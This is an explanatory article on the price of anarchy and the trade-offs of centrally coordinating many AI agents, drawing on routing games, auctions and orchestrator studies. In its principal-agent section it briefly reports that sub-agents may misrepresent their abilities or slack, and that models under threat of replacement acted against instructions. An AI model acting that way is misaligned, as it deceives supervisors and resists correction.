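# The price of anarchy and central coordination of many AI agents

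## What the price of anarchy measures and what a central coordinator does

The price of anarchy is a number from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. It compares the outcome when every member of a group looks after itself with the best outcome a planner could have arranged for the whole group. Two computer scientists introduced it in 1999 to study traffic on the internet, where no authority assigns the routes. Researchers have since applied it to roads, auctions, wireless networks and teams of robots, and lately to AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on someone's behalf, often using a language model. Whoever runs many such agents has to decide whether to put them under a central coordinator (one program, agent or organisation that assigns tasks or routes to the others), let them choose for themselves, or mix the two. How strongly a high price of anarchy supports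 using a coordinator depends on exactly what the number measures.

### Pigou's two roads

In this theory, an agent is anything that makes a choice and bears a cost for it. A selfish agent minimises its own cost and ignores the cost it puts on others. The standard example of how selfish agents affect one another goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station along one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it, so it takes 0.3 hours when 30% of them do. There are so many drivers that no single one changes x noticeably.

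A selfish driver has no reason to use the wide road. The narrow one never takes more than an hour, and it takes less whenever anybody stays off it. So everybody uses the narrow road, x rises to 1, and every trip takes an hour. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

A planner who could place the drivers would choose x to make the average time as short as possible:

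$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1$$

The expression is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers take an hour and the other half take thirty minutes. This split is the social optimum, the joint choice with the lowest total cost, regardless of who bears it. The average trip takes one hour when drivers choose selfishly and 3/4 of an hour at the optimum, a ratio of 4/3.

The gap arises because drivers don't account for the delay they cause others. One more car on the narrow road spends x hours there and also slows the share x of the traffic already on it, so total time on that road grows at the rate 2x. The planner stops adding cars to the narrow road when 2x reaches 1, the number of hours the wide road takes, but drivers choosing for themselves keep joining it until x reaches 1. The planner's solution would not last without the planner, because anyone on the wide road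 could switch and arrive in half the time.

### Worst and best equilibrium

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, turned this comparison into a general measure. They called it the coordination ratio; the name that stuck, price of anarchy, is in the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009). For agents with costs it is

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total cost of the worst equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total cost}}$$

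In Pigou's example, all equilibria have the same total cost because each driver is negligibly small, so it doesn't matter that the price of anarchy uses the worst one. The choice of equilibrium starts to matter when agents are large enough to notice their own effect. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives a version of the two roads with n drivers, in which the narrow road costs each user the number of cars on it and the wide road costs each user n. With four drivers, it is an equilibrium for all of them to use the narrow road, at a cost of 4 each and 16 in total. If one driver moves to the wide road, the total falls to 13. This is also an equilibrium, because that driver's cost is 4 on either road. The optimum is two drivers on each road, for a total of 12. The price of anarchy is therefore 16/12, or 4/3, as in Pigou's example. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead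 of the worst, and here it is 13/12.

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, interpret the price of stability as the cost of the best plan that one could propose to selfish agents without any of them abandoning it. In one of their examples, k users all need a connection between the same two points. One link costs 1, another costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody switches, and the group pays k times what it needs to. If everyone uses the cheap link, nobody wants to switch either. The price of anarchy, which uses the worst stable outcome, is therefore k, and the price of stability, which uses the best, is 1.

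Here a coordinator only has to announce the cheap link and needs no power over the users. On Pigou's roads, every equilibrium costs 4/3 of the optimum, so drivers would not keep following advice alone, and a coordinator has to command them or change what the roads cost them. The price of anarchy can be high in both situations, so a high value does not determine which kind of coordinator is needed. Many cases lie between these two. Anshelevich and colleagues also describe k users who could all share one path for a total cost slightly above 1, while user number i has a private path that costs 1/i. The last user's share of the common path is a little more than 1/k, so that user leaves. This raises the share of each remaining user, and the next one leaves too, until everyone is on a private path. With four users, the only stable outcome costs about 2.08, against an optimum of just over 1.

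Work on auctions defines the price of anarchy using value instead of the cost used in work on traffic. A price of anarchy of 63% in an auction means that the worst equilibrium achieves 63% of the best possible value, so lower numbers are worse.

### The planner in the denominator

The optimum in the formula belongs to a planner who knows every road and every agent's costs, works out the best assignment for free, meets no disobedience and never breaks down. The ratio is therefore a ceiling on what coordination can gain over an equilibrium. If the price of anarchy is P, perfect coordination saves at most the fraction 1 − 1/P of what selfish agents pay, which for Pigou's commuters is a quarter. A real coordinator that cost them more than fifteen minutes each, in fees, delays and breakdowns, would leave them worse off than anarchy did. (Agents that have not yet settled into an equilibrium may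 lose more than the ratio allows for, and then there is more to save.)

*Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008), a short survey, presents centralised solutions as a trade-off. Halpern defines a centralised solution as one in which each agent is told exactly what to do and must do it. Such a solution may serve the group better, but somebody has to enforce it, and it tends to be more vulnerable to failure. Halpern offers the price of anarchy as a measure of how much better it can be, but gives no measure of the enforcement burden or the added vulnerability.

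The ratio also leaves out the work of computing the optimum and gathering the information needed to find it. Computing the optimum is NP-complete in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's scheduling problem, so no known method is fast on every large case. On a retail platform with many sellers, according to *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026), a planner could learn the best joint prices only by pooling data on all products and coordinating price experiments across them.

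A central coordinator of AI agents also needs information that is hard to collect. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The alternative is a central router that uses a record of what each agent is good at. Someone has to measure the agents' abilities and keep the record up to date, which gets harder as the number of agents grows. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) similarly argues that top-down systems assume a fixed layout or a planner with full information, and ignore the cost of running each agent. Both papers favour auctions, which may bias the comparison, but a central coordinator needs this information whether or not the alternative is an auction.

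The ratio can also overstate the loss from selfish behavior, because researchers usually compute it for a whole class of games and report the worst case. For the auctions that Trivedi and colleagues study, the general guarantee is the 63% mentioned above, but the losses in their simulated prompt markets were often much smaller than this guarantee allows.

### Conflict, miscoordination and missing information

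Groups of agents also lose value for reasons other than selfishness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and some of them could have done better without making the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, such as in a market.

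Pigou's commuters are in conflict in this sense, even though none of them wants to harm the others. The planner's solution makes half of them better off and nobody worse off. Strictly speaking, the price of anarchy measures only the loss from this kind of conflict, which arises because each agent correctly pursues its own objective.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters built in the mismatch, so the result doesn't estimate how often such failures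 happen in real use, but it shows that agents can block an ambulance even when each follows its own rule correctly. If such agents can communicate, they can easily avoid the problem, because one can announce what it will do, the others can adapt, and none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. If they are right, the case for a coordinator will increasingly rest on conflict, where announcements are not enough.

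The literature does not always use "price of anarchy" in the strict sense. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest example, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and each picks its link by a coin toss. Half the time they pick the same link, so the expected load on the busier link is 3/2, while the optimum is 1. Neither agent gains from sharing a link, and they could have avoided it by agreeing beforehand who would use which.

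*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) applies the ratio to agents that all maximise the same objective, so a paper with "price of anarchy" in its title may involve no selfish agents. Agents with a shared objective can still settle on a worse outcome than the best available. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both work on task A, 2 if both work on task B, and nothing if they split up. If both are on A, neither gains by switching alone. If they can switch together, the only stable outcome is for both to work on B. The paper treats centralisation as a matter of degree by letting groups of up to k agents choose jointly. A system of n agents is fully distributed when k = 1 and fully central when k = n.

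Missing information is another separate cause. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou distinguished it from lack of coordination at the outset, and Hammond and colleagues treat it as a risk factor that can lead to miscoordination or conflict. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) studies agents that see the actions of only some of the others, or of none. Even if commuters on Pigou's roads all want to keep the average travel time low, they will waste time if they cannot tell how full the narrow road is. A coordinator who sees no more than they do cannot help them, but a traffic report can.

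The price of anarchy depends on whose costs are included in the sum, which matters when agents can collude. In the retail example above, the benchmark is the sellers' joint revenue. If their products are substitutes, a planner who maximises that revenue raises prices. The revenue sellers lose by competing is then counted as a loss from anarchy, even though buyers gain from the lower prices.

### From one team to a whole economy

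The reach of a coordinator's authority depends on who owns the agents. The narrowest scope is one owner's team, such as a company's twenty language-model agents working on one piece of software. The owner sets all the goals and can overrule any agent. Conflict should be rare unless the owner rewards the agents separately, and most of the loss will come from miscoordination or missing information.

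On shared infrastructure, such as a road network or a market for prompts, the agents belong to many owners and one operator runs the resource. The operator can set charges and rules but not the agents' goals. Theorists developed the price of anarchy for this setting, and it fits best there.

The widest scope is an economy of agents with different owners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants that both want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for payment from the other, then spends the money on something its own user cares about more. There may be no single party that can see the state of the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions, common rules and ways to establish trust, not a central planner. An orchestrator that helps a team of five agents is therefore weak evidence for putting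 an economy under one authority, because an economy has no single owner who can command every agent and see the whole system.

### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to organize a team of language-model agents and measures the overhead of each, meaning the work the team does beyond what a single agent would need.

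| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Who settles the result | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to a collector | Nobody: the collector joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent talks to every other | The agents, through rounds of debate | 263% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator talks to each agent | The orchestrator | 285% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, plus some talk between agents | The orchestrator, with help from the exchanges between agents | 515% |

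An orchestrator is a central coordinator of language-model agents, usually itself a language model. It splits up the task and monitors progress. Its design also determines how the team combines its results, whether the orchestrator may override an agent, what the team remembers from one round to the next, and when the work stops. Kim and colleagues call this steering coordination and distinguish it from communication, which is only the passing of messages. In a decentralised team, the agents do both at once, exchanging findings and setting the direction in the same debate. Kim and colleagues use "decentralised" narrowly; in the broader sense of a system whose agents choose for themselves, whether or not they communicate, the independent team is also decentralised.

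All four teams work on a common task, so their losses are not a price of anarchy in the strict sense. The overheads do measure the burden of coordination, which the theory sets at zero. An orchestrator adds a large overhead (285%), but removing it saves little if the agents then have to discuss everything among themselves (263%). Only the team whose agents don't talk to each other has a low overhead, and it has no check on its members' mistakes. Whether the checking justifies the overhead varies a great deal from task to task.

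## The case for one coordinator over many agents

The argument for a central coordinator needs more than a price of anarchy above 1, and its strongest form has four premises. First, selfish agents can lose far more than Pigou's commuters do. Second, giving them new options can make them even worse off. Third, a coordinator with the same information can decide at least as well as any team of delegates. Fourth, an owner can program software to follow assignments, which nobody can do with drivers. All four are true under some conditions, and much of the disagreement is about whether those conditions hold.

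### Steeper congestion, larger losses

Selfish drivers on Pigou's roads take a third longer than they need to. The loss is greater when congestion sets in more abruptly. Suppose the narrow road takes x to the power d hours, where x is still the share of drivers on it. With d = 10, the trip takes 21 minutes when 90% of drivers use the road and an hour when all of them do. As before, selfish drivers all use it, and the average trip takes one hour. The planner chooses x to minimise

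$$x \cdot x^d + (1-x)\cdot 1 = x^{d+1} - x + 1$$

This is lowest where (d+1)x^d = 1, so the planner puts a share (d+1)^(−1/d) of the drivers on the narrow road, and their trip takes 1/(d+1) hours. Substituting this share gives the lowest possible average. Dividing the selfish average of one hour by it gives

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{1}{1 - d\,(d+1)^{-(d+1)/d}}$$

| d | Share the planner puts on the narrow road | Trip on the narrow road | Average trip | Price of anarchy |
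|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 minutes | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.5 minutes | 17 minutes | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 18.3 |

Roughgarden (2007) reports in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that the ratio grows without limit, roughly as d divided by its natural logarithm. The row for d = 4 matters in practice because transport researchers often use cost functions of that degree. Queues can be worse. In a standard model, the delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the server's processing rate and x is the rate at which requests arrive. The delay rises sharply as x approaches u, and Roughgarden reports that the price of anarchy for such delays is unbounded. AI agents that send requests to a shared server face delays of roughly this kind.

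These figures apply only at the worst possible level of traffic. With d = 10, if traffic falls below 79% of its original level, the planner also puts everybody on the narrow road, and selfish choice loses nothing. If traffic doubles, the ratio falls to about 1.56. Theorists can also put an upper bound on the loss for many kinds of cost function, and the case for independent agents starts there. A defender of coordination can reasonably reply that operators don't like to pay for idle capacity, so they run roads and servers near the level where the loss peaks. But this supports having a coordinator for busy periods more than having a permanent one.

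### When a new road makes every trip longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found an example in which a free improvement harms everyone. Two routes lead from a suburb to a station. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes an hour. One route begins with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

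Now a builder adds a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the first narrow stretch, cross over, and take the other narrow stretch. Neither stretch ever takes more than an hour, so this is never slower than an old route and usually faster. When everybody does it, each narrow stretch takes a full hour and every trip takes 2 hours. Nobody gains by going back, because an old route now also takes 2 hours.

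A planner who assigned the routes would leave the link empty. If a share m of the drivers crosses it and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 3/2 + m²/2 hours, which is lowest at m = 0. The price of anarchy is 4/3, the same as on Pigou's roads. The ratio alone doesn't show that extra options can hurt selfish agents but never a planner, who can ignore useless ones. The harm can be much greater when travel times depend nonlinearly on traffic. Roughgarden describes networks in which the harm keeps growing with the network's size; in one with 20 junctions, closing nine links cuts everybody's travel time to a tenth.

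*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calls Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver, neither rare nor anomalous, and cites observations of it in New York, Boston and Seoul. *On Information Controls* (2026) notes that the effect is the same when drivers learn of a road that already existed. An operator who gives every agent the same new tool or data feed may therefore slow all of them down.

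In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested whether language-model agents would choose a link that leaves the whole group worse off. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, an older model, chose routes for 40 rounds in a version of the game where the equilibrium cost per agent is 300 without the link and 360 with it. When each prompt contained the full transcript, with everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs, an average of 4.7 agents per round used the link. When the prompt instead summarized the agent's own choices and how much better it could have done, the average was 17.7. Human subjects in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. The clearer feedback helped each agent find its own best route, and the group ended up worse off.

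A planner could instead close the harmful link and let everybody choose freely, but would first have to know which link to close. Roughgarden reports that no efficient method can detect the harmful links in a large network, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems whose answers are quick to check cannot be solved quickly). A planner who controls the routes can avoid this search. When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and travel times rise smoothly, as here, finding the best traffic pattern is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve quickly, and the solution puts no traffic on harmful links. Control over routes can therefore be more useful than control over the road map, provided that drivers go where the planner sends them.

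### What a coordinator with the same information can do

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved the most direct result in favour of one decision-maker. They model a team of language-model agents as a network. Signals S enter from outside, such as a user's request and the results of searches. Each agent turns the signals and messages it receives into messages for agents further along, and the last agent takes an action A. The loss ℓ(A, Y) depends on that action and on an unknown fact Y, such as the right answer to a question. Let V(S) be the lowest expected loss available to a decision-maker who sees all of S. Then for every such network,

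$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \ge V(S)$$

The proof is that a single decision-maker who sees every signal can simulate the network. The decision-maker can work out what each agent would have written, drawing random numbers where the agents do, and then take the action the network would have taken. It can therefore do at least as well as the network, and may find a better action.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The central decision-maker sees everything that any delegate sees, including their private information, and draws the best possible conclusion from it, however much computation that takes. No message loops back to an earlier stage, although a debate with a fixed number of rounds still fits if each agent counts as a new node in each round. The whole team also shares one loss function, so the theorem concerns missing information and poor use of it rather than selfishness, and it doesn't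 strengthen the argument from Pigou and Braess.

This theorem is in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. The revision of October 2026 leaves it out and studies a coordinator that receives short reports and can go back to the underlying records at a cost. Both versions study the information lost in messages to the centre.

Suppose a specialist's evidence makes a fault 90% likely in half of all cases and 60% likely in the other half, but the specialist only ever reports "fault likely". The coordinator's best estimate is then 75% every time. If an inspection is worthwhile whenever a fault is more likely than not, the coordinator loses nothing, because inspecting is right in both cases. If an inspection is worthwhile only above 80%, the coordinator will make mistakes that the specialist would have avoided. For a broad family of scores that reward honest forecasts, Ao and colleagues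 proved in the March version that the loss from communication equals the average distance between the belief the full evidence supports and the belief the message supports. The Brier score, which penalises squared errors, is one of these, and its expected penalty in this example rises from 0.33 with the full evidence to 0.375 with the message. The number of agents and the length of their messages affect the loss only through this distance. Under a logarithmic score, the losses along a chain of agents add up.

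They also measured the effect with 200 multiple-choice questions. A single GPT-4.1-mini agent answered 90.7% correctly. In a chain where only the first agent saw the question, accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In a smaller comparison on 50 questions, three agents scored 75.2% when they passed on probabilities for the four answers and 58.1% when they passed on prose. The test is unusually harsh, because few real systems would hide the question from the agent that has to answer it. The results are better evidence that summaries lose information than that teams are bad at answering questions.

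The October revision shows how much the design of the reports matters. Suppose a booking needs two providers to be free in the same time slot, out of 100, and two specialists each know one provider's free slot. Each specialist may report only one digit of the slot number. If both report the tens digit, the coordinator may need ten further checks of the records to find a shared slot or rule one out. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot can match, and two checks are enough. The reports are equally long and accurate in both designs, but the second requires someone to plan them together beforehand. This is an argument for central design even where the specialists then work alone.

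The theorem holds the signals fixed, so it doesn't cover a team whose members can get outside information that the central decision-maker can't, such as by running a test or reading a record. In the March version, a model answering questions about 200 invented entities got 24.3% right from memory and 82.7% with a lookup tool. Rereading its own notes gives an agent no new signal and can't lower V(S), although it may help an agent that used its notes badly.

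Real agents do use information badly. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested agents built on the model GPT-OSS-120B at planning robot routes. A team of three found collision-free plans in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots, which had a larger task than it could handle well. The team used a protocol that adjusted each agent's objective to account for its effect on the others, and without that protocol it rarely avoided collisions. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers more than 25,000 task runs. In one of its comparisons, with 16 agents, teams with a fixed speaking order and self-chosen roles outscored centrally coordinated teams by 14%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because neither coordinator was the ideal reasoner that the theorem assumes.

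More fundamentally, the theorem counts against an orchestrator that splits up a task and reads its workers' reports, because such an orchestrator doesn't see all the signals and is itself the last agent in a delegated network. The theorem supports using a single agent that sees all the signals, wherever that is feasible.

### The reasons engineers give

The best-known argument of this kind among engineers is the case for a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 post by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), Cognition reasons that every action involves unstated decisions, such as a choice of style or programming interface. Sub-agents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions, so they make conflicting ones, and somebody then has to reconcile the parts. Passing along the full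 history helps but doesn't solve the problem for agents that work at the same time. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* reports that Cognition relaxed the rule in 2026 to let extra agents research or review as long as only one writes. This is close to central coordination, because one agent controls the product while others help search for information.

Others defend an orchestrator over many agents for reasons that have little to do with selfishness. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists global consistency, oversight and clear points at which people can intervene, and accepts that the design brings delays and a single point of failure. *AIOS* (2024), a design for an operating system for agents, puts all the queues for shared resources into one scheduler, because this simplifies coordination and lets each component focus on its own work. *InconLens* (2026) calls centralised systems one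 of the most widely used designs and adds that the orchestrator's messages give a compact record of the whole task. Such a record is useful to anyone who has to find out why a team failed. These are good reasons, but the price of anarchy measures none of them, and an owner could accept them all even if selfish behaviour caused no loss of efficiency.

### Obedience when one owner has all the agents

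In the optimum for d = 10, a fifth of the drivers spend an hour on the wide road while the rest arrive in five and a half minutes. Any driver on the wide road could save more than 54 minutes by disobeying the plan and switching roads, compared with 30 minutes on Pigou's original roads. As the congestion gets steeper, the plan saves more time but becomes harder to enforce.

If one company owns all the vehicles, this problem largely disappears. The company cares about the total travel time, not which vehicle has the slow trip, and it can program each one to accept its route. This is the best reason to think that central coordination suits AI agents better than it suits people.

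However, common ownership doesn't produce coordination by itself. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes reports of driverless cars from the same company blocking one another in narrow junctions and car parks. Two identical cars that meet head-on in a narrow corridor reason identically and make the same move, but one of them has to wait. Each may follow its instructions perfectly, but those instructions don't give the cars different roles. A coordinator could assign the roles, and so could a convention, such as giving priority to the car going uphill.

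Language-model agents may not do as they are told. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a supervising agent is like an employer. It can't see everything its sub-agents have read or how they reached their answers, and checking takes effort. If a sub-agent's goals also differ from the supervisor's, it can misrepresent its abilities before it gets the task or do the task badly afterwards. They cite experiments in which models under threat of replacement acted against their instructions.

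Their example of a gold mine shows what obedience is worth to an employer. Hard work finds 2,000 dollars' worth of gold with probability 2/3 and 500 dollars' worth otherwise, and slack work reverses the odds. An employer who could command hard work without paying for it would expect 1,500 dollars. One who can't observe effort and pays nothing extra gets slack work and expects 1,000. A bonus of 100 dollars for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the employer's expected profit to about 1,433. At least in this simple case, the bonus recovers most of what the employer loses by being unable to command hard work.

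This weakens the obedience premise but doesn't much support using independent agents. An agent that works against its supervisor is unlikely to behave better without one. The owner of a large team therefore still has to pay for monitoring or incentives, and should subtract that cost from what coordination saves.

### Obedience when the owners differ

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, describe two engineers whose coding agents work in the same repository. Alice's agent patches a security bug in the login code while Bob's agent reorganises the same files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so nobody can impose a resolution. Connecting two orchestrators doesn't help, because they then need a coordinator of their own. Qian and colleagues point out that A2A, a widely used standard for delegating tasks between agents, covers only agents that share an owner.

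The information a coordinator needs also becomes harder to get. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) notes that many classical methods assume the coordinator knows every agent's objectives. A company may refuse to reveal its agents' objectives to a coordinator that also serves its competitors, or may lie about them to get better assignments.

Owners can still agree to a coordinator with limited powers. In MPAC, agents announce what they intend to change, and a coordinator puts the changes in order and detects overlaps. It freezes the disputed files if nobody resolves a conflict in time, and an arbiter the owners have accepted can settle the conflict. In a test with three agents reviewing code, coordination took 3 seconds, compared with 69 when a person handled the agents one at a time. That is a slow baseline, and the test doesn't compare MPAC with agents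 that talk directly to each other.

A coordinator can also work with agents that are free to refuse. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, give the example of a ride-hailing platform whose drivers may decline orders. One driver avoids long trips and another works only when fares are high. They argue for a central dispatcher because the best assignment depends on all these hidden preferences at once. Their system estimates each agent's preferences from its responses and sends it requests that suit it. However, their benchmark is the best result available when agents respond in their own way, which can be worse than the social optimum used to calculate the price of anarchy.

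Payments can also get agents to cooperate when they can't be relied on to obey. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) studies a principal who assigns tasks to agents with private information and must make both participation and honest reporting worthwhile for each agent. The need for such incentives may favour having a central coordinator. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026), where self-interested agents take part in a joint learning process, removing the central coordinator or trusted third party weakened the guarantee that honesty is in each agent's interest, and stronger guarantees required higher payments from the agents.

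The premise that agents will obey the coordinator does not hold as stated when they have different owners. The coordinator then needs either people's agreement or assignments attractive enough to accept. Both approaches are useful, but neither can impose the optimum, so the full saving that the price of anarchy allows for is harder to achieve.

### If the optimum is too hard to compute

The best traffic pattern is quick to compute only because each driver is negligibly small. Assigning tasks that can't be split is harder, as in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's scheduling problem, and planning the paths of many robots is difficult for similar reasons. The coordinator may also have to keep track of the agents' possible preferences. If each of ten agents has one of four possible sets of preferences, there are about a million combinations, and with twenty agents about a trillion. Shi and colleagues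 show that if each agent's response depends only on its own preferences, and two further conditions hold, a coordinator can keep a separate estimate for each agent and lose nothing. For twenty agents, that takes only 80 numbers. The coordinator still has to choose among the joint assignments, whose number also grows exponentially.

A coordinator is worth having if it does better than the agents would without it, even if it doesn't find the optimum. Where the price of anarchy is 3.5, as on the two roads with d = 10, a plan with twice the optimal total travel time still takes over 40% less time than the selfish equilibrium. On Pigou's original roads, a plan with twice the optimal time would take 50% more time than leaving everybody alone.

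## The case for letting agents decide for themselves

If the price of anarchy in a system is at most 1.05, even a perfect planner can improve on the outcome of selfish choices by less than 5%. A proof that the ratio is small is therefore an argument against central control, and theorists have found many. Some hold for every network, so an operator can use them without knowing the road layout or the number of agents.

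### Why a larger network is no worse

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that if travel times are linear, the total travel time of selfish drivers is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Linear means that a road carrying x drivers takes ax + b hours, where a and b are at least zero. The result assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic (nonatomic routing), but it holds for any number of roads, origins and destinations. Pigou's two-road example reaches 4/3, so no network of linear roads, however large, can do worse.

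Roughgarden later showed that two parallel roads are the worst case for almost any type of cost function. One way to prove this is to compare each road of the network with a pair like Pigou's. Suppose f drivers use a road in equilibrium, so that it takes c(f) hours. Imagine a spare road beside it that always takes c(f) hours, however many drivers use it. A planner could leave y drivers on the real road and move the rest to the spare one. If α is the largest price of anarchy that any such pair can produce, then

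$$y\,c(y) + (f-y)\,c(f) \;\ge\; \frac{f\,c(f)}{\alpha}$$

For a linear road, the planner's best option is to move half the drivers off it. This saves af²/4 from a total of af² + bf. The saving is at most a quarter of the total, so α is 4/3.

Now let y be the traffic that the road carries in the optimum of the whole network, and add up the inequality over all roads. The terms y·c(y) add up to the optimal total time, and the right-hand side adds up to the equilibrium total divided by α. The terms (f − y)·c(f) add up to zero or less, because they compare the equilibrium routes with the optimal ones at equilibrium travel times, when every driver already has the fastest route. The optimal total is therefore at least the equilibrium total divided by α. Drivers whom a planner moves off a real road have to take other routes, none of which was faster to begin with. A planner gains at least as much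 by moving them to the imaginary spare road, because it never gets congested.

The ratios given earlier for steeper congestion, such as 2.15 for d = 4 and 3.51 for d = 10, are therefore also upper bounds. According to Sakos, they hold for every network whose travel times are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients. The linear bound also limits Braess's paradox. The new link in the earlier example lengthened every trip by a third, from 1.5 to 2 hours, which is the most that adding roads can lengthen trips in a linear network with one origin and one destination.

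Roughgarden and Tardos show that a planner can't improve on selfish routing when every road's travel time is strictly proportional to its traffic (b is zero everywhere). A driver compares routes by adding up ax over their roads. The planner adds up 2ax, which includes the delay to others, but doubling every number doesn't change which route is shortest. In linear networks, losses arise only where roads differ in how much of their travel time depends on traffic.

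### Agents large enough to slow themselves down

An AI agent that sends big jobs to a few servers noticeably slows each server it uses. Theorists call routing with such agents atomic, and the loss from letting them choose for themselves can be larger than when each agent is negligibly small. In an example by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, three agents sit in a circle and each owns a first and a second machine. Every machine takes as many minutes as it has users. An agent can run its job on its own two machines, or on both machines of the agent to its left and the first machine of the agent to its right.

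If all three agents use their own machines, each job takes 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all three use the others' machines, every first machine has two users and every second machine has one, so each job takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes and the total is 15. An agent that switched back alone would share its first machine with two others and its second with one, so its job would still take 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The 15-minute arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 15/6, or 5/2.

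No atomic congestion game with linear costs has a higher ratio. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, derives this with a method called smoothness. Let s be any outcome (a list of everybody's choices), C(s) its total cost and C_i(s) the cost to agent i. Let s\* be the optimum. Consider what agent i would pay if it alone switched from its choice in s to its choice in s\*. A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if these hypothetical costs always satisfy

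$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. That gives C(s) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s), and if μ is below 1, rearranging gives

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}$$

What remains is to find λ and μ for linear costs. Suppose a machine has z users in s and y users in the optimum. Each of the y agents, switching to it alone, would find at most z + 1 users there, including itself. Together they would pay at most ay(z + 1) + by for that machine. For whole numbers y and z at or above zero,

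$$y(z+1) \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z^2$$

so the amount is at most 5/3 of the machine's total cost in the optimum plus 1/3 of its total cost in s. Adding up over all machines gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the ratio is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The inequality is false for some fractions (try y = z = ½), which is why large agents need a separate treatment from fluid traffic.

The bound worsens quickly as costs get steeper. If each machine's cost grows with the square of its number of users, the same steps give λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, which bound the ratio at about 9.6. For negligibly small agents, the bound is 1.63. The theory therefore offers only a weak guarantee to an operator with a few large agents and steep congestion, but a much stronger one to an operator with thousands of small agents.

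### Learning without ever settling

Real agents may never reach an equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium in which every agent sticks to one choice, and in others finding one takes impractically long. Smoothness bounds still apply because their proof uses the equilibrium only once, to show that each agent does no worse than it would by switching to its choice in the optimal outcome. The inequality that defines smoothness holds for every outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

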